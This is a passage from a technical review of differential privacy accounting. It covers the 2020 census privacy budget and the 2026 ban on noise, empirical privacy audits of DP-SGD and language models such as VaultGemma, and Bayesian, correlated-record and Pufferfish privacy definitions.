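The figure of 19.61 is the sum of the two rounded epsilons, and the unrounded values add up to 19.62. The budget document gives 17.44 because it adds the ρ values first and then converts the total.

The order matters because the largest term in the conversion grows with the square root of ρ, so a small budget converted by itself gives a disproportionately large ε. The housing tables account for less than 3% of the total ρ. They add 0.3 to ε when the Bureau converts the whole budget at once, but 2.47 when it converts them separately.

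The mechanism satisfies both guarantees, since anything that satisfies the one with ε = 17.44 also satisfies the one with ε = 19.61. The total also depends on the conversion formula. The simple formula given earlier for zCDP converts the same ρ to ε = 18.20. Terada and colleagues found that the Bureau's code uses a tighter formula than the one the Bureau's researchers named in their published description of the system.

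### The same guarantee on the pure epsilon scale

Even ε = 17.44 makes the guarantee look far weaker than it is. An attacker might narrow the census down to two neighbouring databases and try to tell which is real. If the attacker's false-alarm rate is 1%, the guarantee with ε = 17.44 and δ = 10^−10 allows a detection rate above 99.99999%, while the original zCDP guarantee limits it to 69.8%.

Terada and colleagues calculate the lower limit directly from ρ. Any attack reduces the published tables to a yes or a no. Further processing can't weaken a zCDP guarantee, so the guarantee also limits how much more often the attacker can say yes for one database than for the other. The limit is the highest detection rate that meets this condition.

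They then express the limit as an epsilon that readers can compare with other guarantees. Under pure differential privacy, an attacker with false-alarm rate α can have a detection rate of at most

min{ e^ε × α, 1 − e^−ε × (1 − α) }.

The operationally equivalent epsilon is the smallest pure ε that allows the same detection rate as the original guarantee. For a maximum detection rate g, it is

ε_α = max{ ln(g/α), ln[(1 − α)/(1 − g)] }.

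The table gives the highest detection rate under each description of the redistricting file, with the equivalent epsilon in brackets.

| Description | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 17.44, δ = 10^−10 | over 99.99999% (17.44) | over 99.99999% (17.44) | over 99.99999% (17.44) |
| zCDP with ρ = 2.63 | 69.8% (4.25) | 94.7% (2.94) | 96.2% (3.18) |
| Gaussian approximation | 48.7% (3.89) | 74.2% (2.70) | 84.4% (2.13) |

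The figures in the last row come from approximating the Bureau's discrete noise as ordinary Gaussian noise with μ = √(2ρ), or about 2.29. Nobody has proved that these figures are upper limits for the discrete noise. But Kifer and colleagues simulated the Bureau's noise a million times for each of two databases, and their detection rates match the approximation to two decimal places.

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, examined the same guarantee in 2022. Terada and colleagues report that JASON calculated a detection rate of 99.9999997% from the announced ε and δ, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It reduced this to 99.7% by trying other (ε, δ) pairs derived from the same ρ. The difference between 99.7% and 69.8% is also slack, because each of those pairs discards part of the zCDP guarantee.

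Even an epsilon of 3 or 4, though much lower than 19.61, permits strong attacks. If a test with a 1% false-alarm rate reaches the 69.8% limit on true positives, a positive result multiplies the attacker's odds by about 70. That would raise a prior of 50% to 98.6% and a prior of 1% to 41%. Under the Gaussian approximation, the median privacy loss in the worst case is 2.63, so an attacker who started at 50% would end up more than 93% sure of the truth half the time.

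These figures assume a strong adversary and two candidate records that affect the counts as differently as possible, so few real attackers would cause a privacy loss close to them. Terada and colleagues conclude that nobody should judge the census's protection mainly by the figure of 19.61. That is reasonable, but someone who wants protection against the strong adversary could still find the corrected figures too high.

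The equivalent epsilon also holds only at the stated false-alarm rate, and for Gaussian noise it grows without limit as that rate falls. Under the approximation, it is about 5.4 at a rate of 0.1% and nearly 9 at a rate of one in a million. These low rates matter to an attacker who searches a large population for a rare trait, because a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms among a million people.

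Terada and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range of equivalent epsilons and the false-alarm rates it covers. For the redistricting file, the range would be 2.93 to 4.25 for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. The agency should also publish ρ, because it can add ρ values across later releases but can't add equivalent epsilons.

The way an agency reports a guarantee can also affect its choice of noise. If it adds noise of variance 2 to a count, Laplace noise gives a pure ε of 1, while the usual conversion for Gaussian noise gives an ε of 4.49 at δ = 10^−10. Neither is safer in every case, despite the large gap in ε. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the highest detection rate is 2.7% for Laplace noise and 5.3% for Gaussian noise. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, it is 82% for Laplace noise and 76% for Gaussian noise. An agency that requires the same ε after conversion will add far more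 Gaussian noise than Laplace noise, and may then wrongly conclude that Gaussian noise is inherently less accurate.

### How much noise could the Bureau have saved?

Terada and colleagues keep the Bureau's zCDP guarantee and describe it better. Su and colleagues replace it with an exact calculation for the demographic and housing file, and also show how much less noise would have met the same guarantee.

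The calculation is difficult because the noise takes only whole-number values. A sum of ordinary Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so its probabilities are easy to find. The probabilities for a sum of discrete Gaussian variables oscillate around the normal curve and have no simple formula when the variances differ, as they do in the census. The calculation must also be very precise. In an example for this file, Su and colleagues use ε = 26.34 and δ = 10^−10, which requires errors much smaller than δ/e^ε, or about 4 × 10^−22.

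In a 2025 paper, the same three researchers had simplified the problem by using the add-or-remove convention instead of the Bureau's replacement convention and by assuming that all the counts in a calculation had the same noise variance. Even then, each budget allocation took about 1,000 hours of processor time. The Bureau used 43 different allocations, because some places skip certain geographic levels. Replacing a person in one place with a person in another can involve any two of these allocations, or the same one twice, which makes 946 pairs to check.

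The 2026 method drops both simplifications and takes about half an hour per allocation. It rewrites the probability of a large privacy loss as an integral, then estimates it from values at evenly spaced points. Most of these values are too small to matter, and the program can identify them in advance and skip them. In one case, this cut the number of points from about a million to 203. Su and colleagues could then run the calculation for all 946 pairs and take the worst result as the guarantee for the whole file.

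Recalculating the guarantee showed that the Census Bureau could have reduced the variance of the noise by between 15.08% and 24.82% without weakening the guarantee. This would have lowered the noise's standard deviation by about 8% to 13%, for example from 30 to between 26 and 28 for a block count.

The privacy guarantee for the published tables was stronger than the Bureau stated, but the Bureau can't remove the extra noise from them now. For a new release, it could use the method while choosing its budget. A single calculation, for the allocation that skips no levels, gave an ε within 0.5% of the exact figure for the whole file, so the Bureau would need the full set of 946 calculations only at the end.

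### Totals published without noise

None of these guarantees cover everything the Bureau published. It released exact figures for the population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and student dormitories. Statisticians use the term "invariants" for figures that a privacy system leaves unchanged.

Suppose an attacker knows every census record except Jessie's. The attacker counts the other residents of Pennsylvania and finds one fewer than the published total, so Jessie must live there. No amount of noise in the other tables can hide this. If she had lived in Massachusetts, Pennsylvania's published total would have been impossible, so no finite epsilon bounds the privacy loss.

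The guarantee for the published tables therefore covers only pairs of databases with the same invariants. It limits what the noisy counts add about Jessie's age, her race or which part of Pennsylvania she lives in, but not what the state totals reveal. Su and colleagues' example of a replacement is someone moving from Philadelphia to Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their calculation for this example applies only to the noisy counts, because the exact state totals would distinguish the databases before and after the move.

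Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026), in *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics*, argue that this restriction is consistent with the purpose of differential privacy. The Constitution requires exact state totals, so nobody could have protected the information they contain. The guarantee covers what an attacker could learn beyond those totals. The argument is weaker for a total that an agency chooses to keep exact.

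The restriction also makes epsilons harder to compare. Bailie and colleagues show that one kind of swapping, similar to the method used in 2010, can satisfy a form of differential privacy if its invariants (the totals it leaves unchanged) are taken as given. But the 2020 system has different invariants, so its epsilon rests on different assumptions about what the attacker already knows.

### The June 2026 ban on noise

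Many users of census data objected to the noise itself, and on June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned it in *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis may not add random values to any statistical product. The preferred method is coarsening, or publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers or grouping ages. The agencies may withhold values (suppression) only as a last resort.

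The order names accurate and objective information as the department's primary aim and declares noise inconsistent with its policies. It includes no estimate of the errors noise causes or of the disclosure risk without it. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) adds that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. It explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, but not products already published, including the 2020 census. The Bureau plans to release trial tables for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

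Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the order took effect immediately, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' technical experts. On August 4, the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the latest one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the order had directly caused the delay.

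Dwork and other privacy researchers argue in *An American privacy emergency* (2026) that the order will make the statistics less useful, less private or both. They also consider it politically motivated, pointing to the Center for Renewing America, a policy group that had complained that differential privacy would prevent anyone from working out individuals' citizenship status, even if the census asked about it. Johnson and Bowen note in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves practice closer to the 1980 census standards, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

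The complaint about accuracy has some basis. Desfontaines, who opposes the ban, acknowledges that the 2020 figures were less accurate than the 2010 figures and that their errors were harder to ignore. Exact accounting could have removed some of that error without reducing privacy, but Su and colleagues did not release their method until June 30, less than four weeks after the ban.

### What can accounting say about tables without noise?

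Coarsening data doesn't necessarily prevent disclosure. Dwork and the co-signers describe a county with two towns, each of which has one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid publishing the size of any company's workforce, the Bureau releases only the total for each town and the total for each industry. Suppose these totals are 50 workers in North Bend, 70 in South Bend, 65 in brewing and 55 in bottling. Anyone who knows that the North Bend brewery employs 30 people can work out by subtraction that the North Bend bottler employs 20 and that each South Bend company employs 35.

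Suppression has a similar weakness. If an agency hides every count below five but publishes the total, a reader may be able to recover a hidden count by subtracting the other counts from the total.

Differential privacy can't give a useful ε for such tables. A given database always produces the same output, so the log-ratio for two neighbouring databases is either zero or infinite. If the Bureau rounds to the nearest ten, counts of 522 and 523 both become 520, and the table reveals nothing about which is true. But 524 becomes 520 and 525 becomes 530, so an attacker who knows the 524 other people in a group can tell for certain whether Jessie belongs to it. Because the definition has to cover this case, the rounded count has no finite ε unless δ is 1, which permits complete disclosure.

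A coarsened table can be safe in practice against an observer who knows little about the other residents. A Bayesian calculation can show this for an assumed observer, but the result may change if the Bureau publishes an overlapping table. With noisy tables, the Bureau could add the ρ values and state a limit that held for every observer with the same invariants. Without noise, it can look for combinations of tables that reveal a value and attack its own releases, as it did with the 2010 tables, but a failed attack sets no limit on what someone with better outside data could learn.

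## What do attacks on trained models say about the gap?

When an attack on a privately trained model reveals far less than the proven bound allows, the bound may be too high for an observer with that attacker's access, or a better attack may exist. Published audits contain clear examples of both.

### Training as thousands of noisy answers

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each training record, the trainer calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error on that record. The usual private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), repeats four steps.

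1. Choose a random batch of records and calculate each record's gradient.
2. Clip the gradients, which means shortening any that are longer than a fixed length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each parameter's total.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters a small distance in the direction that reduces the error.

Each round is a noisy sum query in which one record changes the sum by at most C. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) describes the whole training run as a series of such queries. A round that certainly includes the record has μ = 1/σ, and T such rounds together have μ = √T/σ. Random batches lower the total μ, because most rounds leave the record out and the observer doesn't know which ones include it.

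Standard accounting composes the privacy losses from all the training rounds, as if the observer saw the model after each one. The bound also covers someone who sees only the finished model, because that model is the last in the series. It may be too high for this observer, but a tighter bound is hard to derive because the finished model mixes the noise and gradients from every round.

Trainers have good reason to hope that the bound is loose, because stronger privacy guarantees lower accuracy. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, cite results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The best classifier with an ε of about 1 labelled 60% of the images correctly, and accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8. Without differential privacy, accuracy is above 99%.

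### From error rates to a lower bound

An auditor usually plants a distinctive record, known as a canary. The auditor trains many models with the canary and many without it, then runs an attack that guesses which are which. The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of models with the canary that the attack flags. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of the other models that it flags. The formula for the census's equivalent epsilon, adjusted for δ, turns these rates into a lower bound:

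ε ≥ max{ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR], ln[(1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)] }.

*Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 100 models trained with a canary and 100 trained without it. The attack flags 65 of the models with the canary and 25 of those without, and δ is 0.05, far larger than in real deployments. The two terms are 0.88 and 0.69, and the estimate of ε is the larger one, 0.88.

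With 200 models, the measured rates could differ from the true ones by several percentage points. Auditors usually calculate a separate confidence interval for each rate. In this example, that gives a 95% interval for ε of 0.295 to 1.489, so the auditor can claim only that ε is at least about 0.3.

The number of models also limits how large a privacy loss an audit can detect. Even if an attack guesses correctly for all of 2,000 models, the lower bound on ε at 90% confidence is about 5.6 to 6.3, depending on the type of interval, so an audit of that size could not confirm an ε of 8.

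### A posterior for epsilon

In 2023, the need to train many models was a major obstacle to auditing. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues reduced the number needed by giving each error rate a weak prior and updating it with the attack's results. Each value of ε allows only certain pairs of error rates. The posterior probability of those pairs is the probability that ε is no higher than that value.

For the same 200 models, this method narrows the 95% interval to between 0.522 and 1.268. Using a separate interval for each rate gives a wider result because it allows for both rates being at their worst at once, which is unlikely. In tests on text and image classifiers, the Bayesian intervals were up to 40% narrower than earlier ones for the same 1,000 samples. In a simulation, the number of samples needed to estimate ε to within 0.15 fell from about 1,500 to 500.

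This posterior describes the training procedure under one attack and gives no information about a particular person. Suppose an observer is 50% sure that Jessie's record was in the training data, and an attack with the error rates above flags the model. The flag multiplies the observer's odds by 65/25, or 2.6, which makes the observer 72% sure. If the auditor trained more models and measured the same rates, the interval for ε would shrink, but the observer would still be 72% sure about Jessie.

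The upper end of the interval is not a privacy guarantee either, because a stronger attack could exceed it. For one image classifier with a proven ε of 10, the Bayesian method gave a 90% interval from 0.15 to 6.4, while the older method gave one from zero to infinity. The narrower interval shows how little this attack achieved, but the true ε could still be above 6.4.

### Choosing the best threshold afterwards

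An attack normally gives each model a score and flags those above a threshold. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that many auditors try several thresholds on the same results and report the one with the highest lower bound. This favours thresholds that did well by chance.

When Dorseuil and colleagues reanalysed earlier audits, the uncorrected lower bounds exceeded the proven upper bounds up to four times more often than the stated confidence levels allowed. Valid methods, such as choosing the threshold on separate data, gave lower bounds 5% to 93% smaller. Uncorrected bounds can make a correct system seem to violate its proven bound, and they make the gap between attacks and proofs look smaller than it is.

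### Audits of language models

Training thousands of large language models for one audit would be far too expensive. A one-run audit instead trains a single model on data that includes a random subset of many canaries, then counts how often the attacker correctly guesses whether a canary was included. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) notes that this method can give a looser bound but makes auditing larger models practical.

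Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, audited Google's Gemma 3 language models after fine-tuning them on the Enron emails, a public collection of an energy company's internal messages. For each type of canary, they planted 3,000 examples in the training data and held out another 3,000 as a control. Their attack measured how much fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of each canary.

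The choice of canary made a large difference. Earlier auditors had used random strings, repeated pairs of rare words and templates filled with invented personal details. Mitchell and colleagues used Gemma to write fictional company emails at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely. The emails were unusual enough to leave a clear trace in the model, but close enough to normal text for the model to learn them.

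They then fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters using almost no noise (σ = 1/256), planting each canary once. A record has μ = 256 for each round that includes it. Over all 2,700 or so rounds, μ would be about 13,000. Mitchell and colleagues consider five rounds more realistic, which gives a μ of about 572, still too large for any useful protection.

Even so, every older type of canary gave an estimated μ below 1.35, and only the new canaries exceeded it. At μ = 1.35, an attack finds 75% of the planted canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of the others, the same error rates as an answer in the coin-toss survey. An auditor who used the older types could have concluded that the proven bound was hundreds of times too high, even though weak canaries caused at least part of the gap.

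The audit can't show how much of the remaining gap is real. With 3,000 canaries in each group, the estimate can't exceed 7.17 even if the attack separates the groups perfectly. Mitchell and colleagues also report the highest estimate over a range of thresholds, so their figures may be slightly inflated.

In another experiment, without differential privacy, they had a fine-tuned model write 100,000 synthetic emails. They trained a second model on those emails and tested it for the original canaries. This attack was far stronger than an earlier one that counted pairs of adjacent tokens (words or parts of words). It still detected canaries less well than a direct attack on the fine-tuned model, which suggests withholding the model gave protection.

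### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025, has a formal privacy guarantee for its whole pretraining run. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports 100,000 training rounds, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences and a σ of about 0.61. The training data came from a mixture of 13 trillion tokens. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

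A long document can span several sequences. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted repeated sequences as separate units. For a text that appears in seven sequences, adding the epsilons gives a limit of 14, with a larger δ, so the limit of 2 doesn't apply to a whole document or its author.

Google tested the model for memorisation with about a million samples of its training data. It gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether the model continued with the next 50, either exactly or with differences of up to 10%. It detected no memorisation. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some memorisation, although *Gemma 2* (2024) reported a rate below 0.1% for its models.

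This result is consistent with the guarantee but doesn't show whether ε = 2 is tight. Reproducing 50 tokens of a text is much harder than revealing whether the text was in the training data, so a model could pass this test and still be vulnerable to membership inference. Google's report gives no lower bound on ε. The protection also reduced VaultGemma's performance to about that of non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

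### Full access and the final model

Audits come closest to the proven bound when the attacker can see and control the most. According to Cebere and colleagues, Milad Nasr and colleagues reached the bound in 2021 with an attacker who controlled the dataset, the batches and the training settings, and saw every intermediate model. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues nearly reached it with an attacker who controlled none of these but could insert gradients and watch every round.

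Earlier attackers who saw only the final model did much worse. They typically planted an image with the wrong label, then checked how well the finished model predicted that label. Cebere and colleagues thought this attack might be weak because a mislabelled image doesn't always produce a gradient of the maximum length C. They instead let the attacker choose the gradients directly, before training began. The attacker puts the full length C into a single parameter and checks after training how far that parameter has moved. In a large network, the real data barely affects any one parameter, so the effect of the planted gradients stands out.

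In the CIFAR-10 audits, the gap between the attack and the proven bound depended strongly on how many rounds the attacker could influence. When the crafted gradient entered all 250 rounds, the attack matched the bound at δ = 10^−5, so hiding the intermediate models gave no extra protection. The attack with the mislabelled image fell well short of the bound. Cebere and colleagues then trained for longer and inserted the gradient only every fifth or every 25th round. The proven bound stayed the same, but the crafted-gradient attack no longer reached it and fell further short with the longer interval.

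The match may be less exact than reported, because Dorseuil and colleagues list gradient-injection audits of the final model among those that appear to choose the threshold afterwards. An ordinary image might also be unable to produce such gradients, though Cebere and colleagues cite work showing that one can if the attacker designs the network for that purpose.

Modi and colleagues report that audits have come within about 30% of the proven ε in several settings, including some where the attacker sees only the final model. They then changed DP-SGD to periodically drop the most unusual records, such as those with the longest gradients or surprising labels. Each record's unusualness score depends only on that record and the privately trained model. Dropping the same number of top-scoring records from two neighbouring datasets therefore can't increase the difference between them, and the proven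 ε stays the same.

The audited ε fell to about zero under a wide range of published attacks, with little loss of accuracy. Modi and colleagues conclude that either the filtered method is more private than the proof shows, or auditors need better tests. A low result is unsurprising because the filter removes exactly the kind of record that auditors plant. They also looked for remaining records that the filtering might have exposed, and found none as exposed as the canary had been under ordinary DP-SGD.

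### Does hiding the steps provably help?

Hiding the intermediate models could help in some cases. Suppose a record affects only the first round, and later updates don't depend on the current parameters. Each later round then adds fresh noise but no further information about the record. After T rounds, the total noise has grown by a factor of √T, so μ for the final model is 1/(σ√T), down from 1/σ after the first round. With σ = 1 and 25 rounds, μ falls from 1 to 0.2. For an observer who saw the model after the first round, μ would still be 1.

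In real training, later gradients depend on the current parameters, so they can carry a record's influence forward. Researchers can limit this effect when the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, is convex. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) explains that bounds from composition keep growing as training continues, while the privacy loss from the final model alone may level off. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) compares two proof methods that give bounds of this kind.

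The loss functions of neural networks are not convex. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) proves that the privacy loss can still level off if the loss function is smooth and the parameters are confined to a bounded region. But the bound grows with the square of the region's size, rather than in proportion to it as in the convex case. Cebere and colleagues consider a similar restriction used in earlier work unrealistic for large networks.

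No such result can hold for every loss function. In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) constructed a loss function that makes the final model reveal as much as the whole series of intermediate models. In each round, the function calculates the evidence that the target's record is present and stores the running total in the higher digits of a parameter, where later noise is unlikely to disturb it. Each record in a huge dataset contributes a small part of this total, so clipping doesn't remove it. The attacker can read the total from the finished model. Over 10,000 training runs, the measured ε matched the proven values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, although Annamalai did not calculate confidence intervals.

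Cebere and colleagues built another worst case, in which the target's record affects only the first round. Later gradients push a single parameter as far as clipping allows, in a direction that depends on whether the record seemed present after the first round. They tested up to 25 rounds with batches of 1 to 16 records. When the batch was large enough relative to the noise, the later rounds preserved all the evidence and the proven bound was tight. With smaller batches, the noise hid some of that evidence, and the measured loss settled at a constant below the bound. They point out that Annamalai's construction implicitly relies on a large batch, so it does not capture the possible benefit of small ones.

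For small batches, this is evidence that the proven bound is too high for someone who sees only the final model, though a better attack might still close the gap. For large batches, no general proof can lower the bound, so when an attack fails, either the attack is weak or the dataset and loss function happen to reveal less than the worst case. VaultGemma is clearly a large-batch case, with batches of about 518,000 sequences and a σ of only 0.61. Proving a smaller ε for its published parameters by hiding the intermediate steps would therefore require its loss function to have some special property. Annamalai leaves open whether commonly used loss functions have such a property.

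## When does a privacy figure understate disclosure?

Most of the gaps described so far make a privacy figure overstate disclosure, but a figure can also understate it if it rests on a false assumption about the observer or the people in the data. Even a correct figure can mislead if it covers only one record, one day or one set of answers and a reader takes it to cover more.

### Realistic priors and unusual people

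The worst-case guarantee protects every record that someone might have, including records that almost never occur. Triastcyn and Faltings, in *Bayesian Differential Privacy for Machine Learning*, consider this wasteful for model training. A hospital that trains a model on heart traces has little reason to hide whether its data included a piece of music. They therefore treat the record that differs between two neighbouring datasets as a random draw from a distribution μ of typical data. A mechanism satisfies their Bayesian differential privacy if

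P(L ≥ ε_μ) ≤ δ_μ,

where the probability covers both the mechanism's noise and the draw of the record.

In DP-SGD, standard accounting assumes that a record can move the gradient sum by the full clipping length C. Triastcyn and Faltings instead estimate from the training data how far typical records move it, and add a margin for records that the sample may have missed. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this lowered ε from 8.0 to 0.51 at δ = 10^−5. An undecided attacker could become 99.97% sure at an ε of 8.0, but only 62% sure at 0.51.

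The Bayesian figure applies only to typical people. In ordinary approximate differential privacy, δ allows for rare noise, but δ_μ also allows for rare records. Suppose a mechanism prints the full record of anyone with a disease that affects one person in 200,000, and reveals nothing about anyone else. It satisfies the Bayesian definition with δ_μ = 10^−5 and any ε_μ above zero. In a database of a million patients, it discloses the full records of about five people, and they are the same five every time it runs. The mechanism fails ordinary differential privacy at any δ below 1, because that definition must hold for those five records as well.

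In a milder example from Triastcyn and Faltings, a small town publishes a noisy mean income, and one resident earns far more than everyone else. A high mean suggests that this person lives there. Triastcyn and Faltings accept that such a person is hard to hide, but they expect the guarantee to be much stronger for the other residents.

Triastcyn and Faltings recommend clipping the gradients, so that an ordinary differential privacy guarantee still covers people who don't fit the distribution. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, such a person would have only the guarantee given by the ordinary ε of 8.0, or possibly a weaker one. In some experiments, they added less noise to the Bayesian version to speed up training, which raises the ordinary ε.

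An assumption about what the attacker knows can similarly hide a disclosure. Lowy, Li and colleagues point out in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* that many definitions that assume an uncertain attacker permit algorithms that leak some people's data outright. Their definition avoids those failures. It assumes the attacker knows a pool of 2n candidate records, from which the owner drew n at random.

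In one of their simulations, the pool held 12 records, two of them extreme outliers. A mechanism with an ordinary ε of 10 had an ε of only 0.123 under their definition, so the attacker could be right about a person's presence at most 53% of the time. That limit holds only while the attacker doesn't know who else is in the dataset. An attacker who knew the other five records in it, including an outlier, could easily infer whether the target was there.

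### Using a prior to choose epsilon

A data owner who uses realistic priors only to choose ε keeps the worst-case guarantee. Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, ask the owner to specify a risk profile, which gives the largest acceptable ratio of posterior to prior for each prior. Each point on the profile implies a maximum ε, and the owner uses the smallest of these maximums.

Suppose a healthcare provider wants to publish counts of people with a certain cancer. It decides that an observer's belief that a particular person is among them may at most triple or rise to 10%, whichever is higher. This rule is strictest for an observer whose initial belief is one in 30, where the two limits are equal, and it gives an ε of about 1.17. Limiting every observer to a tripling, including observers who are unsure what the person's record contains, would require an ε of about 0.55.

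If the provider misjudges which priors matter, some observers may learn more than it wanted. But Kazan and Reiter stress that the chosen ε limits every attack, not just the one used to select it.

Bell, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy*, also start from a prior, but they add the cost of mistakes. A statistician wants to learn about the population and an imaginary adversary wants to learn about the data. The owner chooses the mechanism that minimises

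R_B − λR_E,

where R_B is the statistician's expected loss, R_E is the adversary's, and λ sets the price of privacy.

In the simplest example, a medical record has a 25% chance of being a sensitive yes, and missing a yes is ten times as bad for the adversary as a false alarm. The best version of randomised response gives the false answer 3/13 of the time, which corresponds to an ε of 1.20. A reported yes then raises the adversary's belief that the true answer is yes from 25% to 53%.

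Bell and colleagues next let the owner choose any mechanism. The best one under the same criterion reveals 70% of the yes records with certainty, yet R_E is 0.75, the same as if the owner published nothing. Because a miss carries such a heavy penalty, an adversary with no information already guesses yes for everyone. Proof that a record is a yes doesn't change that guess, so the measured risk stays the same even though the adversary's belief that the record is a yes rises from 25% to 100%.

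This mechanism does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε, because one of its outputs is impossible when the true answer is no. The criterion is useful for choosing among mechanisms that already satisfy differential privacy, but it does not by itself rule out complete disclosure.

### Relatives and other related records

Kazan and Reiter's limits assume that the observer can't infer anything about other people's records from one person's record. This assumption often fails for families. Suppose Jessie lives with four relatives, and a disease infects either the whole household or nobody in it. A hospital publishes the number of infected patients, adding Laplace noise with ε = 1.

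Changing only Jessie's record changes the count by 1, which would let an undecided observer become at most 73% sure that she is infected. But an observer who knows about everyone outside the household compares a count that includes all five relatives with one that includes none. These counts differ by 5, so the odds can rise by a factor of e^5, and the observer can become 99.3% sure. Leaving Jessie's record out of the database would barely help her, because the observer could still become 98.2% sure from the other four records.

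The strong adversary is no longer the worst case here. Someone who already has the relatives' records can work out Jessie's status without the count, so someone who knows less can learn more from it.

Zhao (2017), in *Composition Properties of Bayesian Differential Privacy*, describes a definition for related records that Yang, Sato and Nakagawa proposed in 2015. It shares the name Bayesian differential privacy with Triastcyn and Faltings's definition but has a different purpose. Let x_K be the records that an attacker knows, and let x and x′ be two possible values of the target's record. The definition requires

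P(ω | x, x_K) ≤ e^ε × P(ω | x′, x_K)

for every output, every target and every set of known records. The probabilities average over the unknown records, taking into account how they depend on the target's. For Jessie's household, this gives an ε of 5.

Zhao also offers a proof that these epsilons add across queries. The proof multiplies the probabilities of the separate answers, which is valid only if the answers are independent once the target's record and the known records are fixed. The answers all depend on the same unknown records, so they are not independent.

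The sum can be too low. Suppose Jessie has a 50% chance of being infected. If she is, her son has a 50% chance of catching the disease from her, and he can't catch it any other way. A hospital publishes 40 noisy counts of infections in this family of two, each with an ordinary ε of 0.1. Under the definition for related records, each count has an ε of about 0.168. The sum is 6.7, which would limit the change in an observer's odds to a factor of about 820. But if all 40 noisy counts are 2 or higher, the odds that Jessie is infected rise by a factor of about 1,500.

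### Pufferfish privacy

Pufferfish privacy is a more general framework in which the owner specifies both the secrets to protect and the priors that observers might hold. For each pair of secrets s₁ and s₂, such as "Jessie is infected" and "Jessie is not infected", and for each prior θ on the list, it requires

P(ω | s₁, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(ω | s₂, θ).

This limits how far the output can move the odds between the two secrets, including through other people's records. The difficulty is that a mechanism can meet the requirement perfectly once and fail completely when someone runs it again. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, construct several examples. In the smallest version of one of them, three patients each have an independent 50% chance of testing positive. The mechanism tosses a coin to decide which of two facts to publish:

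- whether the second patient's result matches the first patient's, and whether the third's does;
- whether the number of positive results is odd or even.

Either fact by itself leaves every patient's probability at 50%, so the mechanism has an ε of zero. Together, the two facts determine all three patients' results. For example, if the other two patients' results match the first patient's and the number of positives is odd, then all three tested positive. An observer needs three runs on average to see both facts, but adding up the epsilons for those runs would still give zero.

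Bai and colleagues tried protecting more secrets and allowing for more priors, and found that neither step reliably prevents this collapse. They then proved that Pufferfish guarantees can add across queries and survive further processing only if the mechanisms also satisfy inequalities of the kind that define differential privacy. An owner who wants the protection for related records therefore does best to start with an ordinary differentially private mechanism and translate its epsilon:

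ε_Pufferfish = bε + a.

Here b is the number of values in the database that are most closely tied to the secret, and a is the largest log-ratio by which all the remaining values could favour one secret over the other. The owner can divide the values into these two groups at whatever point makes the total smallest.

For Jessie's household, b is 5. Suppose neighbours and colleagues provide further evidence about her, with a equal to 0.2. One count with an ordinary ε of 0.1 then has a Pufferfish ε of 0.7. Ten such counts have an ordinary total of 1 and a Pufferfish total of 5.2, rather than 7, because a is added only once.

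The accuracy of the translation depends on how well the owner knows how the disease spreads. If the owner sets *a* too low, the true Pufferfish ε can exceed the stated one by as much as the error in *a*. The owner could avoid modelling the disease by treating everyone who might be connected as a single group of k people, whose combined ε is kε. But an infectious disease could connect every patient in the database, and the noise needed to hide them all would make the counts useless.

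Defenders of differential privacy reply that it was never meant to prevent such inferences. It limits what an observer can learn because of a person's own record, and the records of Jessie's relatives would have exposed her even if she had stayed out of the database. The reply is correct about the definition, and the no-free-lunch theorem supports it. Under that theorem, according to lecture slides from Duke University (2012), no method can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose or what the attacker knows.

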